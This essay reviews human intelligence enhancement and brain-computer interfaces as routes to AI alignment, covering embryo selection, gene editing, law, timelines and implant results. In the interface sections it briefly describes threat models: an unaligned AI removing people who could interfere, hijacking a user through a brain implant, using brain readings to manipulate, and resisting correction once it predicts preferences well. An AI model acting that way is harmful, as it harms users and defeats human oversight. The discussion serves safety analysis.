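In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one reader estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and said that almost none of them are trying to do anything about AI risk. After Benson-Tilsen questioned the estimate's assumptions, the reader's revised estimates ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million. The reader added that ten years ago one could assume these people had never thought about AI, but that this explanation is less convincing now. The reader concluded that strategic competence, the ability to recognise which problems matter and plan accordingly, depends surprisingly little on intelligence.

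The observation doesn't establish this, because few people of any intelligence work on AI risk. Suppose one person in a million works on it overall, but one in 10,000 does among 7 million very intelligent people. Only 700 of the very intelligent people would work on it, which could easily look like almost none, even though their rate was a hundred times higher. A useful study would compare researchers who have the same knowledge of AI but differ in ability. It would also have to count how many chose to work on AI capabilities, since the most able people may be overrepresented there too.

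Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence probably requires both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. Extra intelligence would help people who have those traits a lot. Others could use it to make up for the missing traits, but only inefficiently. He took this as a reason both to value enhancement and to look for ways to improve the other traits, such as better parenting.

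### Wisdom, values and access

Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, has pointed out that smarter people are not necessarily more rational. He expected cognitive enhancement to be harmful on balance, largely because he accepted Yudkowsky's argument that faster economic growth increases AI risk. Yudkowsky can hold that view of growth and still support enhancement because he wants to halt the race to superintelligence first.

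Benson-Tilsen illustrates the worry about wisdom with a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, they might do little harm, but strength alone would be disastrous. Enhancement could produce a similar imbalance because traits are easier to raise when they can be measured, and IQ is easier to measure than judgement. In part 1 he argues that good judgement is a difficult cognitive task, so more intelligence should improve it. He may be right, but the imbalance would remain if technical ability improved faster than judgement.

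One possible solution is to select for personality as well as intelligence. The commenter on Wei Dai's post has some sympathy for this idea but says the necessary science doesn't exist yet. Even if it did, parents might not choose truth-seeking children more often than ambitious ones who would grow up to run AI companies.

Enhancement, or the life that follows it, could also change what people care about, a concern known as value drift. *If Anyone Builds It* describes humans as "pre-aligned" because even the smartest have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to remain true after modest enhancement, since the brain's structure and emotions would stay essentially the same. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution. They accept that such a group might still try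 to seize power.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* describes several ways enhanced people's values might change or go wrong. The method of enhancement could alter their interests directly. Knowing they are enhanced might change how they see themselves, and always being the smartest person present could make them overconfident. If enhancement is controversial, others might persecute them and leave them bitter or reckless. Parents who choose enhancement despite the objections may be unusually willing to break norms, and may pass this trait on to their children. Society's usual ways of teaching values may also work less well on people who are very different from everyone else.

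All of this is speculative, but the risk probably depends on how large the enhancement is. Very intelligent people already exist, and their motives are recognisably human, which is some reassurance about enhancement within the existing range, but there are no examples beyond it. Anyone who distrusts AI because nobody can inspect its reasoning has some of the same reason to distrust human minds far outside that range. Timing also matters, because an institution can examine an adult's character before enhancing them but can't do this with an embryo.

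Supporters of enhancement also disagree about who should have access to it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a carefully chosen team, which would direct most of the added brainpower to safety work. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access, because he thinks restricting enhancement to people with good intentions would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He also argues that a small group with exclusive use of a powerful technology can escape regulation or start to behave badly, whereas wide access also strengthens the majority who would restrain such a group. But people enhanced under open access would not be selected to work on safety, which is the main advantage of a chosen team. And if the technology reaches a small group first, its members might form a close community, share the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust them.

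### Does enhancement need a pause?

*HIA and X-risk part 2* includes the argument that enhancing human intelligence might not change whether aligned or unaligned AI is built first. Building a powerful aligned AI would probably require the same dangerous capability advances as building an unaligned one, plus the alignment work. So even if enhancement sped up capabilities and alignment research equally, unaligned AI would probably still be built first, and it would arrive sooner.

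Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept this. *If Anyone Builds It* states that enhancement would not work as a plan alongside AI development, because even people well beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't solve alignment quickly in an arms race. They want governments to shut down frontier AI development first, and they invite people who dislike enhancement to support the shutdown anyway.

After resigning in December 2026, an OpenAI researcher who posts as "vie" similarly called for slowing the development of frontier models and using neurotechnology to make people smarter before deciding whether AI should improve itself (quoted in *Coevolution*, Huffman, 2026). Huffman, a software engineer, doubts that anyone could enforce the safeguards this would need.

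Benson-Tilsen places less weight on an immediate shutdown because he thinks advanced AI might still be decades away. But he concedes in his later *FAQ* that reproductive genetics, the method he considers most feasible, would be almost useless if advanced AI arrives within 15 years.

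## How far and how soon could biology raise human intelligence?

Advocates of enhancement mostly want large gains. Benson-Tilsen has 30 to 50 IQ points in mind, and Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers a step or two beyond Einstein. Parents can already buy one kind of genetic enhancement, embryo selection, but it offers less than 10 points. Methods that might do more don't work yet, and most of them would enhance babies, who need decades to become researchers.

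### What embryo selection adds

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces more embryos than a couple needs. In embryo selection, a laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates polygenic scores, which predict the future child's traits. The parents then choose the embryo with the best predictions. The company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected this way in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Early companies predicted only diseases, but two newer ones, Nucleus and Herasight, also predict IQ.

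To work out the expected gain, suppose researchers scale a score to have a standard deviation of 1 in the population. Siblings differ less than strangers because they inherit their genes from the same two parents. About half of the genetic variance lies within families, so siblings' scores have a standard deviation of 1/√2, or 0.71. The best of *n* embryos should therefore score E(*n*)/√2 above the family's average, where E(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution.

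IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. Each extra unit of score therefore predicts 15 × *r* points, where *r* is the score's correlation with intelligence when researchers compare siblings. Putting these together:

expected gain = 15 × *r* × E(*n*) / √2 IQ points

For ten embryos, E(*n*) is 1.54, but the value of *r* is disputed. Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, argues in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that common genetic variants explain at most 14 percent of IQ differences within families. This share is *r*², so *r* can't exceed 0.37, and the best of ten embryos gains at most about 6 points. The writer Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* uses a ceiling of 33 percent, which gives about 9 points. In a 2026 sibling study, *r* was about 0.45 for an existing score, which gives about 7 points.

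| Embryos | E(*n*) | Gain if *r*² = 0.14 | Gain if *r* = 0.45 | Gain if *r*² = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 19.8 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. An eleventh embryo has only a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all of the first ten, and when it does, the margin is usually small. Doubling the gain from ten embryos would take nearly 600.

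Few couples have even ten embryos to choose from. Gwern puts the median at around five, and some embryos fail to survive freezing, fail to implant or miscarry, so parents often end up with their second or third choice. After allowing for these losses, Gwern estimated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points in two groups of real patients. Those estimates date from 2016 and 2017, when polygenic scores were much weaker. Today's scores might raise the gain to a point or two.

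A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the share of people with very high IQs. If embryo selection adds 7.3 points on average and slightly narrows the spread, about 3.5 times as many of the selected children will have an IQ above 145 as would have without selection. But 2 to 3 percent of American babies are born through IVF. Even if all their parents chose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence out of ten, the number of people in that generation with an IQ above 145 would rise by only about 6 percent.

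### The 2026 sibling study

The figure of 0.45 comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, which Wolfram, Moore and colleagues published in April 2026. They built a new score from UK Biobank, a database of volunteers' genomes, health records and test results, but set the siblings aside for testing. They then tested the score on 4,642 sibling pairs from UK Biobank and 736 pairs from ABCD, a study of American children who took a battery of cognitive tests at age 9 or 10.

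Comparing siblings is a good way to test a genetic score for intelligence, because chance decides which of their parents' variants each one inherits. Among unrelated people, a score may predict intelligence partly because it reflects wealth, region or the way parents raise their children. Siblings mostly share those circumstances, so if the one with the higher score also tends to do better on intelligence tests, their own genes are the likely reason. Choosing among a couple's embryos also requires comparing siblings.

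The score's effect among the UK Biobank siblings was about 88 percent as large as in the population. The raw within-family correlation was 0.355, but the UK Biobank test has only 13 questions, and luck affects a person's result. Correcting for this noise and combining the two groups of siblings gives a correlation of about 0.45.

With ten embryos, correcting for noise in the intelligence test raises the expected gain from 5.8 points to 7.3. Some correction is reasonable, since parents care about ability rather than performance on a short test, but its size depends on how noisy the test is. The 7.3 figure assumes a reliability of about 0.6, meaning that about 60 percent of the variation in test results reflects real differences. If the reliability were 0.8, the gain would be 6.5 points.

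The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. One of them, Jonathan Anomaly, speaks for Herasight in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. The team withheld how it built the score because the method is part of a commercial product. All three reviewers initially asked for those details, and one strongly recommended rejecting the paper without them. The team repeated the analysis with a score built from public data and again found that most of the effect remained among siblings. That supports the general finding, but outsiders still can't check how the commercial score reaches its higher accuracy.

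Astral Codex Ten reports that Herasight advertises a gain of about 6 points from five embryos, close to the 5.6 in the table.

### What critics dispute

If *r* is 0.45, the score explains about 20 percent of the differences in intelligence, which seems to exceed Gusev's 14 percent ceiling. The discrepancy comes mostly from correcting for noise in the intelligence tests. Without that correction, the score explains 12.6 percent, just under the ceiling. If the tests behind Gusev's figure were as noisy as UK Biobank's, the same correction would raise his ceiling to about 23 percent, and the best possible gain from ten embryos would be 7.8 points instead of 6.1.

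Other sibling comparisons have been less favourable. *Family income and polygenic scores are independently but not interactively associated* found that, among 5,549 children aged 9 and 10, differences between families accounted for most of the link between the scores and cognitive performance. A twin study described in King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* also found that differences between families contributed substantially to cognitive and educational outcomes. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Wolfram and colleagues left data on years of schooling out of their score because those data predict poorly within families. An independent team could resolve much of the disagreement by testing the commercial score on new siblings.

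Gusev also points out that in UK Biobank, the genetic effects on a person's own IQ had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with their parents' genes. Taken literally, this means variants that raise a child's IQ when inherited tend to go with a lower IQ in the child when only the parents carry them. Gusev doubts that this is causal and thinks it shows that some unknown confounder is distorting the studies, and therefore the scores.

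Selection may also change traits that parents didn't intend to change. Gusev cites genetic correlations between IQ and autism (0.21) and between IQ and conscientiousness (−0.25). The correlation with conscientiousness would matter if alignment research depends on patience as much as cleverness. Wolfram and colleagues checked 20 psychological traits in the American children and found almost entirely favourable associations, with no sign of more autistic symptoms. However, they compared children from different families, so home circumstances could explain part of the pattern. In response to the general worry about unintended changes, Astral Codex Ten argues that parents are glad when an unselected child turns out to be clever, even though the same correlations apply.

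Scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans. The new score kept 66 percent of its effect among African Americans. If the loss is similar within families, their expected gain from ten embryos is 4.8 points.

The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* warns that couples who use IVF only to get a polygenic score reduce their chances of having a healthy baby. IVF raises the risk of high blood pressure in pregnancy and of premature birth, and taking cells from the embryo may do some harm.

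Nobody has yet compared children born from selected embryos with unselected children to see whether the predicted gain appears, and a proper test would take years or decades. But the calculation for embryo selection is fairly simple, and the predicted gain from selecting among ten embryos is far below 30 points under any of the disputed values.

### More eggs and repeated selection

Egg supply limits embryo selection more than sperm supply does. Scientists hope to use in vitro gametogenesis to turn skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which could produce a couple hundred embryos. Anomaly calls the technique a priority for this reason. With 500 embryos and today's best score, the formula gives a gain of about 14.5 points, though each extra embryo costs money to test.

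Iterated embryo selection would go much further. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these to make another set of embryos, and select again. Nobody would have to be born between rounds. If each round added 7.3 points, five rounds would add about 37, enough to reach Benson-Tilsen's range.

The real gain would probably be smaller, partly because each round of selection uses up some of the variation that later rounds depend on. Many variants in a score predict intelligence only because people tend to inherit them together with another variant that affects it, and the genetic reshuffling in each round separates some of these pairs. Researchers have also tested the scores only on ordinary people, so they can't know whether the predictions hold for a genome far outside the normal range.

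Iterated selection also requires reliable control over the whole cycle from stem cell to egg or sperm to embryo and back, without accumulating damage, which is very hard. Gwern guessed about a decade ago that mass-produced eggs were more than 5 years away and iterated selection more than 10, and that iterated selection might not be feasible for decades. Anomaly describes lab-grown eggs as still in the future.

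Gwern also considers building a genome from scratch, which would let designers choose every variant. It would have cost about a billion dollars at the prices of the time, and errors in the finished DNA might have made it unusable.

### Editing many variants at once

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so its gains don't depend on having many embryos. Intelligence is a poor target for editing because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on it.

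Suppose that 10,000 equally important variants together explain 35 percent of the differences in intelligence, and that each comes in two equally common versions. Replacing both copies of the worse version with the better one would then add about a quarter of an IQ point. Five edits would add 1.3 points, and matching the gain from selecting among ten embryos would take about 29. Real variants differ in importance, so editing the strongest first would do better, if researchers knew which ones those were. Selecting embryos by genetic score doesn't require knowing which variants affect intelligence, since a variant can predict intelligence without affecting it.

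Embryo editing has improved quickly. In 2020 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University tried to repair a gene that causes blindness using CRISPR, which cuts through both strands of the DNA. The repair failed in about half of the embryos, and some lost an entire chromosome. In June 2026 the team reported using base editing, which nicks only one strand and changes a single genetic letter, to alter genes involved in cholesterol and blood production, sometimes both in the same embryo, without the widespread damage seen before (The New York Times, 2026). Research described in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* found that early embryos repair damage to one strand well but repair breaks in both much less reliably, which helps explain the difference.

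The edits still missed some cells, leaving embryos with a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Palmgren (2026), in *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely*, also lists unintended changes elsewhere in the genome as a remaining problem. Egli thinks three, four or perhaps five edits may be possible in a single embryo, but says the limit is unknown. Anomaly expects editing many variants to be years away.

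No one can fully check an edited embryo. A laboratory can test a few cells, but the rest may be different, and testing every cell would destroy the embryo. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) calls this a major unresolved obstacle. The Columbia team itself calls clinical use "premature", in a passage quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

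Companies are pressing ahead, but they say their aim is to prevent disease. Origin Genomics, which launched in New York in 2026, says it will work on severe inherited diseases. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the company hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, told the Times that screening embryos in ordinary IVF makes much more sense than a new technique with so many open questions. He suspects that the new technique, once perfected, would appeal to people who want to enhance their babies' traits as well as prevent disease.

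### The law

No country's law explicitly permits heritable editing, meaning edits that a child could pass on to descendants. China's criminal code forbids implanting an edited embryo (BioEdge, *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*). The ban followed the work of the scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and spent three years in prison.

Japan passed its own ban on gene-edited babies in July 2026, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Adnkronos' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025) reported that the government planned for the law to also cover embryos made from lab-grown eggs and sperm. A ban that covered those embryos would stop parents from combining editing with a large supply of eggs.

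The United States blocks clinical trials of heritable embryo editing through a restriction in the annual funding bill for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would have to approve any such trial. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in the House bill for 2027, which passed in June. It would bar the FDA from spending money to receive an application for a trial that creates or modifies an embryo with heritable changes, so no such trial could go ahead. Congress can drop the restriction when it writes each year's bill. The chairman of the House subcommittee that writes the bill removed it from the 2020 version, then accepted an amendment to restore it, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019).

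Martschenko and Trejo write in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that Britain, Germany and France ban polygenic embryo selection, though loopholes remain, while the United States has no rules on it. American law allows embryo selection, the weakest method, but blocks methods that change DNA. Lifting the bans on editing would not help much for now, because nobody knows how to edit for intelligence safely.

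### The calendar

A child conceived in late 2027 would be born in 2028 and turn 25 in 2053. Many researchers do their first important work at about that age, but a prodigy who began at 18 would start in 2046.

AI may well get there first. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens in the 21st century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting events, said 2047. Both dates fall before the child turns 25, and even the prodigy would have only a year before 2047.

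Many people who build AI expect faster progress. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) found that 91 percent of the staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. That is an easier milestone than outperforming professionals in every occupation, and employees of an AI company may be too optimistic. But the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, before most of the year's breakthroughs in mathematics. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the field's 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, so AI is already doing some of the work for which people wanted more geniuses.

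In the simple race model, capability work takes 20 years, so researchers who start after 26 years can't affect the outcome. Even if governments delayed superintelligence until 2040, as the AI Futures Project proposes, a child born in 2028 would be only 12 when the delay ended. Stronger methods would take even longer. If clinics could offer lab-grown eggs by 2035, the first children would turn 25 in about 2061. AI might speed up the laboratory work, but the children would still need the same time to grow up.

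Genetic enhancement of children could still matter if AI progress stalled or governments halted it for several decades. Yudkowsky and Soares want such a halt, so the time enhancement takes is less of a problem for their plan than for one that relies on enhancement alone.

### Enhancing adults

Only methods that work on people already alive can avoid a generation's delay. The main biological candidates are gene therapy and drugs.

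Doctors already use gene therapy to change cells in the blood and eyes, and in 2025 they used customised base editors to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder. Raising intelligence would be far harder, because the editors would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of neurons and make many changes in each one. Under the same illustrative assumptions, a gain of 30 IQ points would take about 120 edits per cell.

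Even that assumes the variants have their full effect in adults. Many of them probably act while the brain is growing, and changing those afterwards would do little. Nobody knows how much of the genetic effect on intelligence can still be changed in adults, and this may be the most important unknown for anyone who wants enhancement to arrive before advanced AI.

If adult gene therapy worked, researchers could measure the result within months or years instead of waiting for a child to grow up, and they could treat people who already work on alignment. The changes would not pass to descendants, so bans on heritable editing wouldn't normally apply. But regulators would still need a reason to allow risky brain treatment in healthy people.

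Drugs are much easier to test and to stop taking. Stimulants can help people who are tired or inattentive, but no existing drug comes close to adding 30 IQ points in healthy adults. A new drug might do better if it restored some of a young brain's flexibility, but it could also disturb memories and skills that depend on stability.

Gusev points out that education raises IQ without any genetic testing. It is the best-established method, but alignment researchers are usually highly educated already.

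## Would brain-computer interfaces help?

Brain-computer interfaces work on adults. If they could raise intelligence, today's alignment researchers could use them without waiting for a new generation to grow up. Robert Long (2021), in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, describes three ways in which interfaces might matter for AI:

- Enhancement: the device makes people more intelligent, and they do better alignment research.
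- Merging: the device joins people to AI so closely that the two act as one.
- Alignment aid: the device records brain data that makes alignment techniques work better.

Long thinks enhancement and merging would need a device that reads from the brain and writes to it. Aiding alignment might need only a device that reads, perhaps with sensors outside the skull.

### Enhancement

To improve someone's thinking, an interface would have to detect what the person was trying to remember or work out, pass the question to a computer, and write the answer back into the brain in a form the person could use. If the answer came back on a screen instead, the device would only be another way to enter input, like a keyboard.

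Brains can learn to use some new signals. Long mentions a 2013 experiment in which rats with an implant learned to perceive infrared light, which they normally can't see. But adding a sense falls far short of improving reasoning, and nobody knows how to write an abstract idea into a brain.

As with genetic enhancement, capability researchers would probably benefit from brain-computer interfaces too. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, suggests an exception if a company that cared about alignment built up a long lead and supplied only alignment researchers. Niplav's example was Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Neuralink now looks less likely to do this because Musk has since founded an AI developer, xAI.

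### Merging with AI

In a 2016 interview that Long quotes, Musk said that the connection between people and their devices "just has a bandwidth issue". He thought that if anyone who wanted a better connection could have one, nobody would need to fear a dictatorial AI, because "we are the AI collectively". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, so humans and AI should become one team. He counts even becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as merging.

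Niplav could find no public explanation of what merging would involve or how it would make AI safe. The idea hasn't become much more precise since then. In *The Merge*, a profile of Neuralink's first patient, Vance describes merging as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

Niplav therefore works through several things it could mean:

- People supply the values. The AI presents possible outcomes, the interface reads how much the person likes each one, and the AI pursues the favourites. The device would have to read preferences accurately, but the brain may not store its ultimate goals separately from its habits and plans.
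- People supply some of the thinking. A person takes over the parts of the AI most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning. The device would have to convey the AI's situation to the person and the person's plans to the AI.
- People supervise. The person follows the AI's reasoning as it happens and overrides bad decisions. The device would have to translate the AI's reasoning into something a human can grasp at the same speed.

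All of these face problems once the AI is much more capable than the person. The human becomes the slowest part of the system, so a rival system without humans will outperform it. An unaligned AI would also have a reason to remove anyone who could interfere with its goals. Niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned, or if it doesn't single-mindedly maximise something. Today's AI systems are not obviously maximisers, so merging could still help under the second condition. But the competitive disadvantage would remain unless governments required every developer to keep a human in the system.

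Merging could also make an unaligned AI more dangerous. People have long practice resisting manipulation through speech, but none resisting direct attacks on their neurons. An AI that could write to someone's brain might take control of that person and use them to act in the physical world. niplav argues that limiting the device to a few brain regions would not necessarily help, because the brain doesn't divide neatly into separate modules. A read-only device avoids this danger, though an AI could still use the readings to learn about human psychology.

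### Brain data for alignment

AI systems learn about people mainly from what they write and say, which leaves out most of what happens in their heads. To help with alignment, a brain-computer interface would record someone's brain activity while they answered questions or judged an AI's work, and developers would use the recordings in training. Long, who credits most of these ideas to conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, describes three uses.

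One use is imitation, in which developers could train a model to reproduce people's brain signals as well as their sentences, in the hope that it would reach its answers in a more human way. Another is feedback, because a judge normally gives an AI's answer a simple rating, while a brain signal might reveal the strength and type of the judge's reaction. A commenter on Long's post imagines separate scores for how funny, exciting or disgusting something is, which few people could report all at once. The third use is value learning, where brain data would help rule out mistaken theories of what a person wants.

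To use brain signals as feedback, someone has to work out which signals indicate approval, probably by comparing them with what people report. Long says it is an open question whether the result would be much better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10. Brain feedback also wouldn't solve one of the hardest problems in supervising advanced AI, which is that the person judging may be wrong. If an AI persuades someone that a flawed plan is safe, their brain signals will show sincere approval of it.

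More data could even make some AI designs less safe. Another commenter gives the example of an AI that accepts correction because it is unsure what people want. Once it can predict what they want accurately, it has less reason to accept correction.

Facial expressions, pupil size and heart rate also give extra information about people's reactions, and measuring them is cheaper than using brain implants. The safety researchers Long spoke to knew of no alignment work that used these signals, partly because language is cheaper and seems more promising. This weakens the case for starting with brain implants, although Long thinks small experiments with external sensors could teach researchers a lot.

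### What implants can do in 2026

Neuralink announced 21 participants in January 2026. By November it had more than 30, and American regulators had cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage testing that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental.

In October, Neuralink reported that one participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second. This measure combines the speed and accuracy with which someone selects targets on a screen. Picking the right square from a grid of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, so the record equals slightly more than one such choice a second. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), people without paralysis manage 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. In *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* (2026),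 a Russian report on the record, Antipov cautions that nobody has verified it independently and that laboratories use different tasks.

The same work made the implant more practical. Brain signals drift, so the software that interprets them needs regular recalibration. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings, and some users then needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

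Speech implants read the brain signals a person produces when trying to talk. On 28 October, Neuralink reported that one participant with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use. The software chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and 5.8 percent of the words it produced were wrong. Neuralink plans to include about six people in the trial, which is mainly meant to check safety, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). 江流川's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026), another Chinese article, points out that Neuralink hasn't said whether 75 was the average or the peak, or whether the participant was reading out a prepared text.

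University teams have published more complete evidence. In a trial at the University of California, Davis, Casey Harrell, who has ALS, used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that he rated 79 percent of more than 180,000 sentences correct or mostly correct and was able to fix another 13 percent. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) gives a higher figure, but Harrell's own ratings are probably a better guide to everyday use.

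Another implant decodes attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes a trial of it with two paralysed people. The faster of them reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6 percent of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026).

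The table compares these results with ordinary speech and typing. The smartphone typing figures come from a blog post, Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors*, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | about 160 | – |
| Neuralink speech implant, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% |
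| Smartphone typing | 36 | 2–5% |
| Finger-typing implant, 2026 | 22 | 1.6% |

All of these implants only read from the brain. Devices that write to it also exist, such as cochlear implants, which have restored some hearing to deaf people for decades, but they deliver fairly simple sensory signals. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists an upcoming trial of an implant to restore vision, after a preclinical test in a blind cat. Every trial on the page is for people with an impairment.

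### What would a wider channel add?

A speech implant that produces 75 words a minute is life-changing for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person who relied on it would communicate at less than half their normal speed. Today's speech implants detect the brain's attempts to move the mouth and throat, and healthy people can already make those movements. Tesla North reports that Neuralink's target is 140 words a minute, which is still slower than conversation.

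Suppose an alignment researcher writes 2,000 words a day. Typing them at 40 words a minute takes 50 minutes. Dictating them at 160 words a minute takes 12.5 minutes, without an implant. An interface that transmitted the words instantly would save only 12.5 minutes more than dictation, which is less than 3 percent of an eight-hour day. The researcher would still spend the rest of the day reading, thinking and running experiments.

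Hubinger asked how much more meaningful data a person would produce in 30 minutes with an interface than at a keyboard. Today's speech decoders are faster than typing but slower than talking. In 30 minutes, a person would produce 1,200 words by typing at 40 words a minute, 2,250 with Neuralink's implant, and 4,800 by talking. To help with alignment, interfaces would therefore have to use brain activity that people don't put into words. Recordings contain plenty of it, but researchers don't yet know how much is useful.

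Hardware capacity is growing faster than people's ability to use it. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports more than 200 bits per second in the company's tests before its human trials, compared with about 40 bits per second for transcribed speech. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk suggests that interfaces might reach a megabit per second in about five years. That is 25,000 times the rate of speech, and nobody makes decisions that fast. A connection that fast would mostly carry raw signals out of the brain or information into it.

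This supports niplav's main objection, that merging is just faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already rate an AI's behaviour, inspect its workings and correct it. If an interface makes a supervisor twice as effective, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. By the same reasoning, if AI capability doubled every year, a supervisor who became ten times as effective would keep up for only another 3.3 years.

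Those years might still be valuable if people spent them on safety work. But a tenfold gain would require faster judgement as well as faster communication. If a supervisor spends nine minutes thinking about an AI's plan for every minute spent taking it in and replying, an instant connection would make the whole task only 11 percent faster. Niplav came to view interface research somewhat more favourably, but still thought other work, such as interpreting the internal workings of AI systems, had a much higher expected value.

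### Would useful devices arrive in time?

In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists spent two hours ranking ways neurotechnology might help with alignment, such as reading human values, enhancing people and emulating whole brains. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that participants generally expected the most helpful approaches to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop. "Cyborgism", which would interleave human and AI thinking, was an exception because they expected it to be slow and difficult but not especially helpful. These are quick group judgements rather than forecasts, but they suggest that the most helpful uses may arrive too late for aligning transformative AI.

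Hardware is one obstacle to better brain-computer interfaces. Electrodes damage some of the cells around them, so engineers can't keep adding more until they cover the whole brain. Light and ultrasound do less harm, but light scatters in tissue and ultrasound gives a blurrier picture. Implants also need long safety trials, especially if the users are healthy, because the surgery wouldn't treat a disability that could justify its risk.

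Earlier devices took decades to reach the market. Surgeons first tried electrodes for restoring hearing in 1957, and American regulators approved a cochlear implant for adults 27 years later, in 1984. Neuralink's first patient received an implant in January 2024. If approval took as long again, it would come in 2051, after the median dates that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters gave for AI that outperforms professionals. AI may shorten the engineering, but it can't as easily shorten the time needed to see whether an implant remains safe. Interfaces have a better chance of helping with alignment early, because that would require only a few volunteers, not an approved product.

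### Risks of an early arrival

An interface that arrives early could also raise the total risk of catastrophe. A company that controls the software in someone's implant could use it to influence what they notice, buy or believe. A government could use implants to monitor people for disloyalty or try to change their values. Niplav cites earlier work suggesting that interfaces could contribute to a stable worldwide totalitarian state, which could be a catastrophe even if AI remained under control.

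Today's devices mostly reveal which movements a person is attempting, so they give little opportunity for this. But Neuralink's 50,000 hours of recordings show that one company can already collect brain data on a large scale and use it to train a model. With electrodes in regions involved in emotion or motivation, similar methods might pick up things the user never meant to share.

Mind reading could also reduce risk. A reliable lie detector might let rival AI developers check one another's promises not to build something dangerous. But it would be just as useful to a government trying to find dissidents.

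Some supporters of neurotechnology propose differential neurotechnology development, which applies differential technological development to brain devices. For AI, that mostly means favouring devices that read brain activity over devices that alter it, since a device that only reads can't directly take control of its user. It might also mean favouring external brain imaging, which volunteers can stop using.

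Reading devices are safer but not harmless. An AI trying to manipulate someone through ordinary conversation could use brain readings to see which arguments were working. Better data about the brain might also give engineers ideas for more powerful AI. The workshop report suggests that secrecy could limit this spillover, but says it would complicate development, and investors may insist on access to the results.

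The order may also be hard to control because medical funding supports much of the work. Blind people have good reason to want devices that write to the brain, and delaying those devices to prevent a speculative misuse would harm them. Funders could avoid this conflict by paying for extra research on devices that read from the brain. That would bring the safer devices sooner, but it wouldn't delay the riskier ones.

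## Would it be safer to emulate human brains before building advanced AI?

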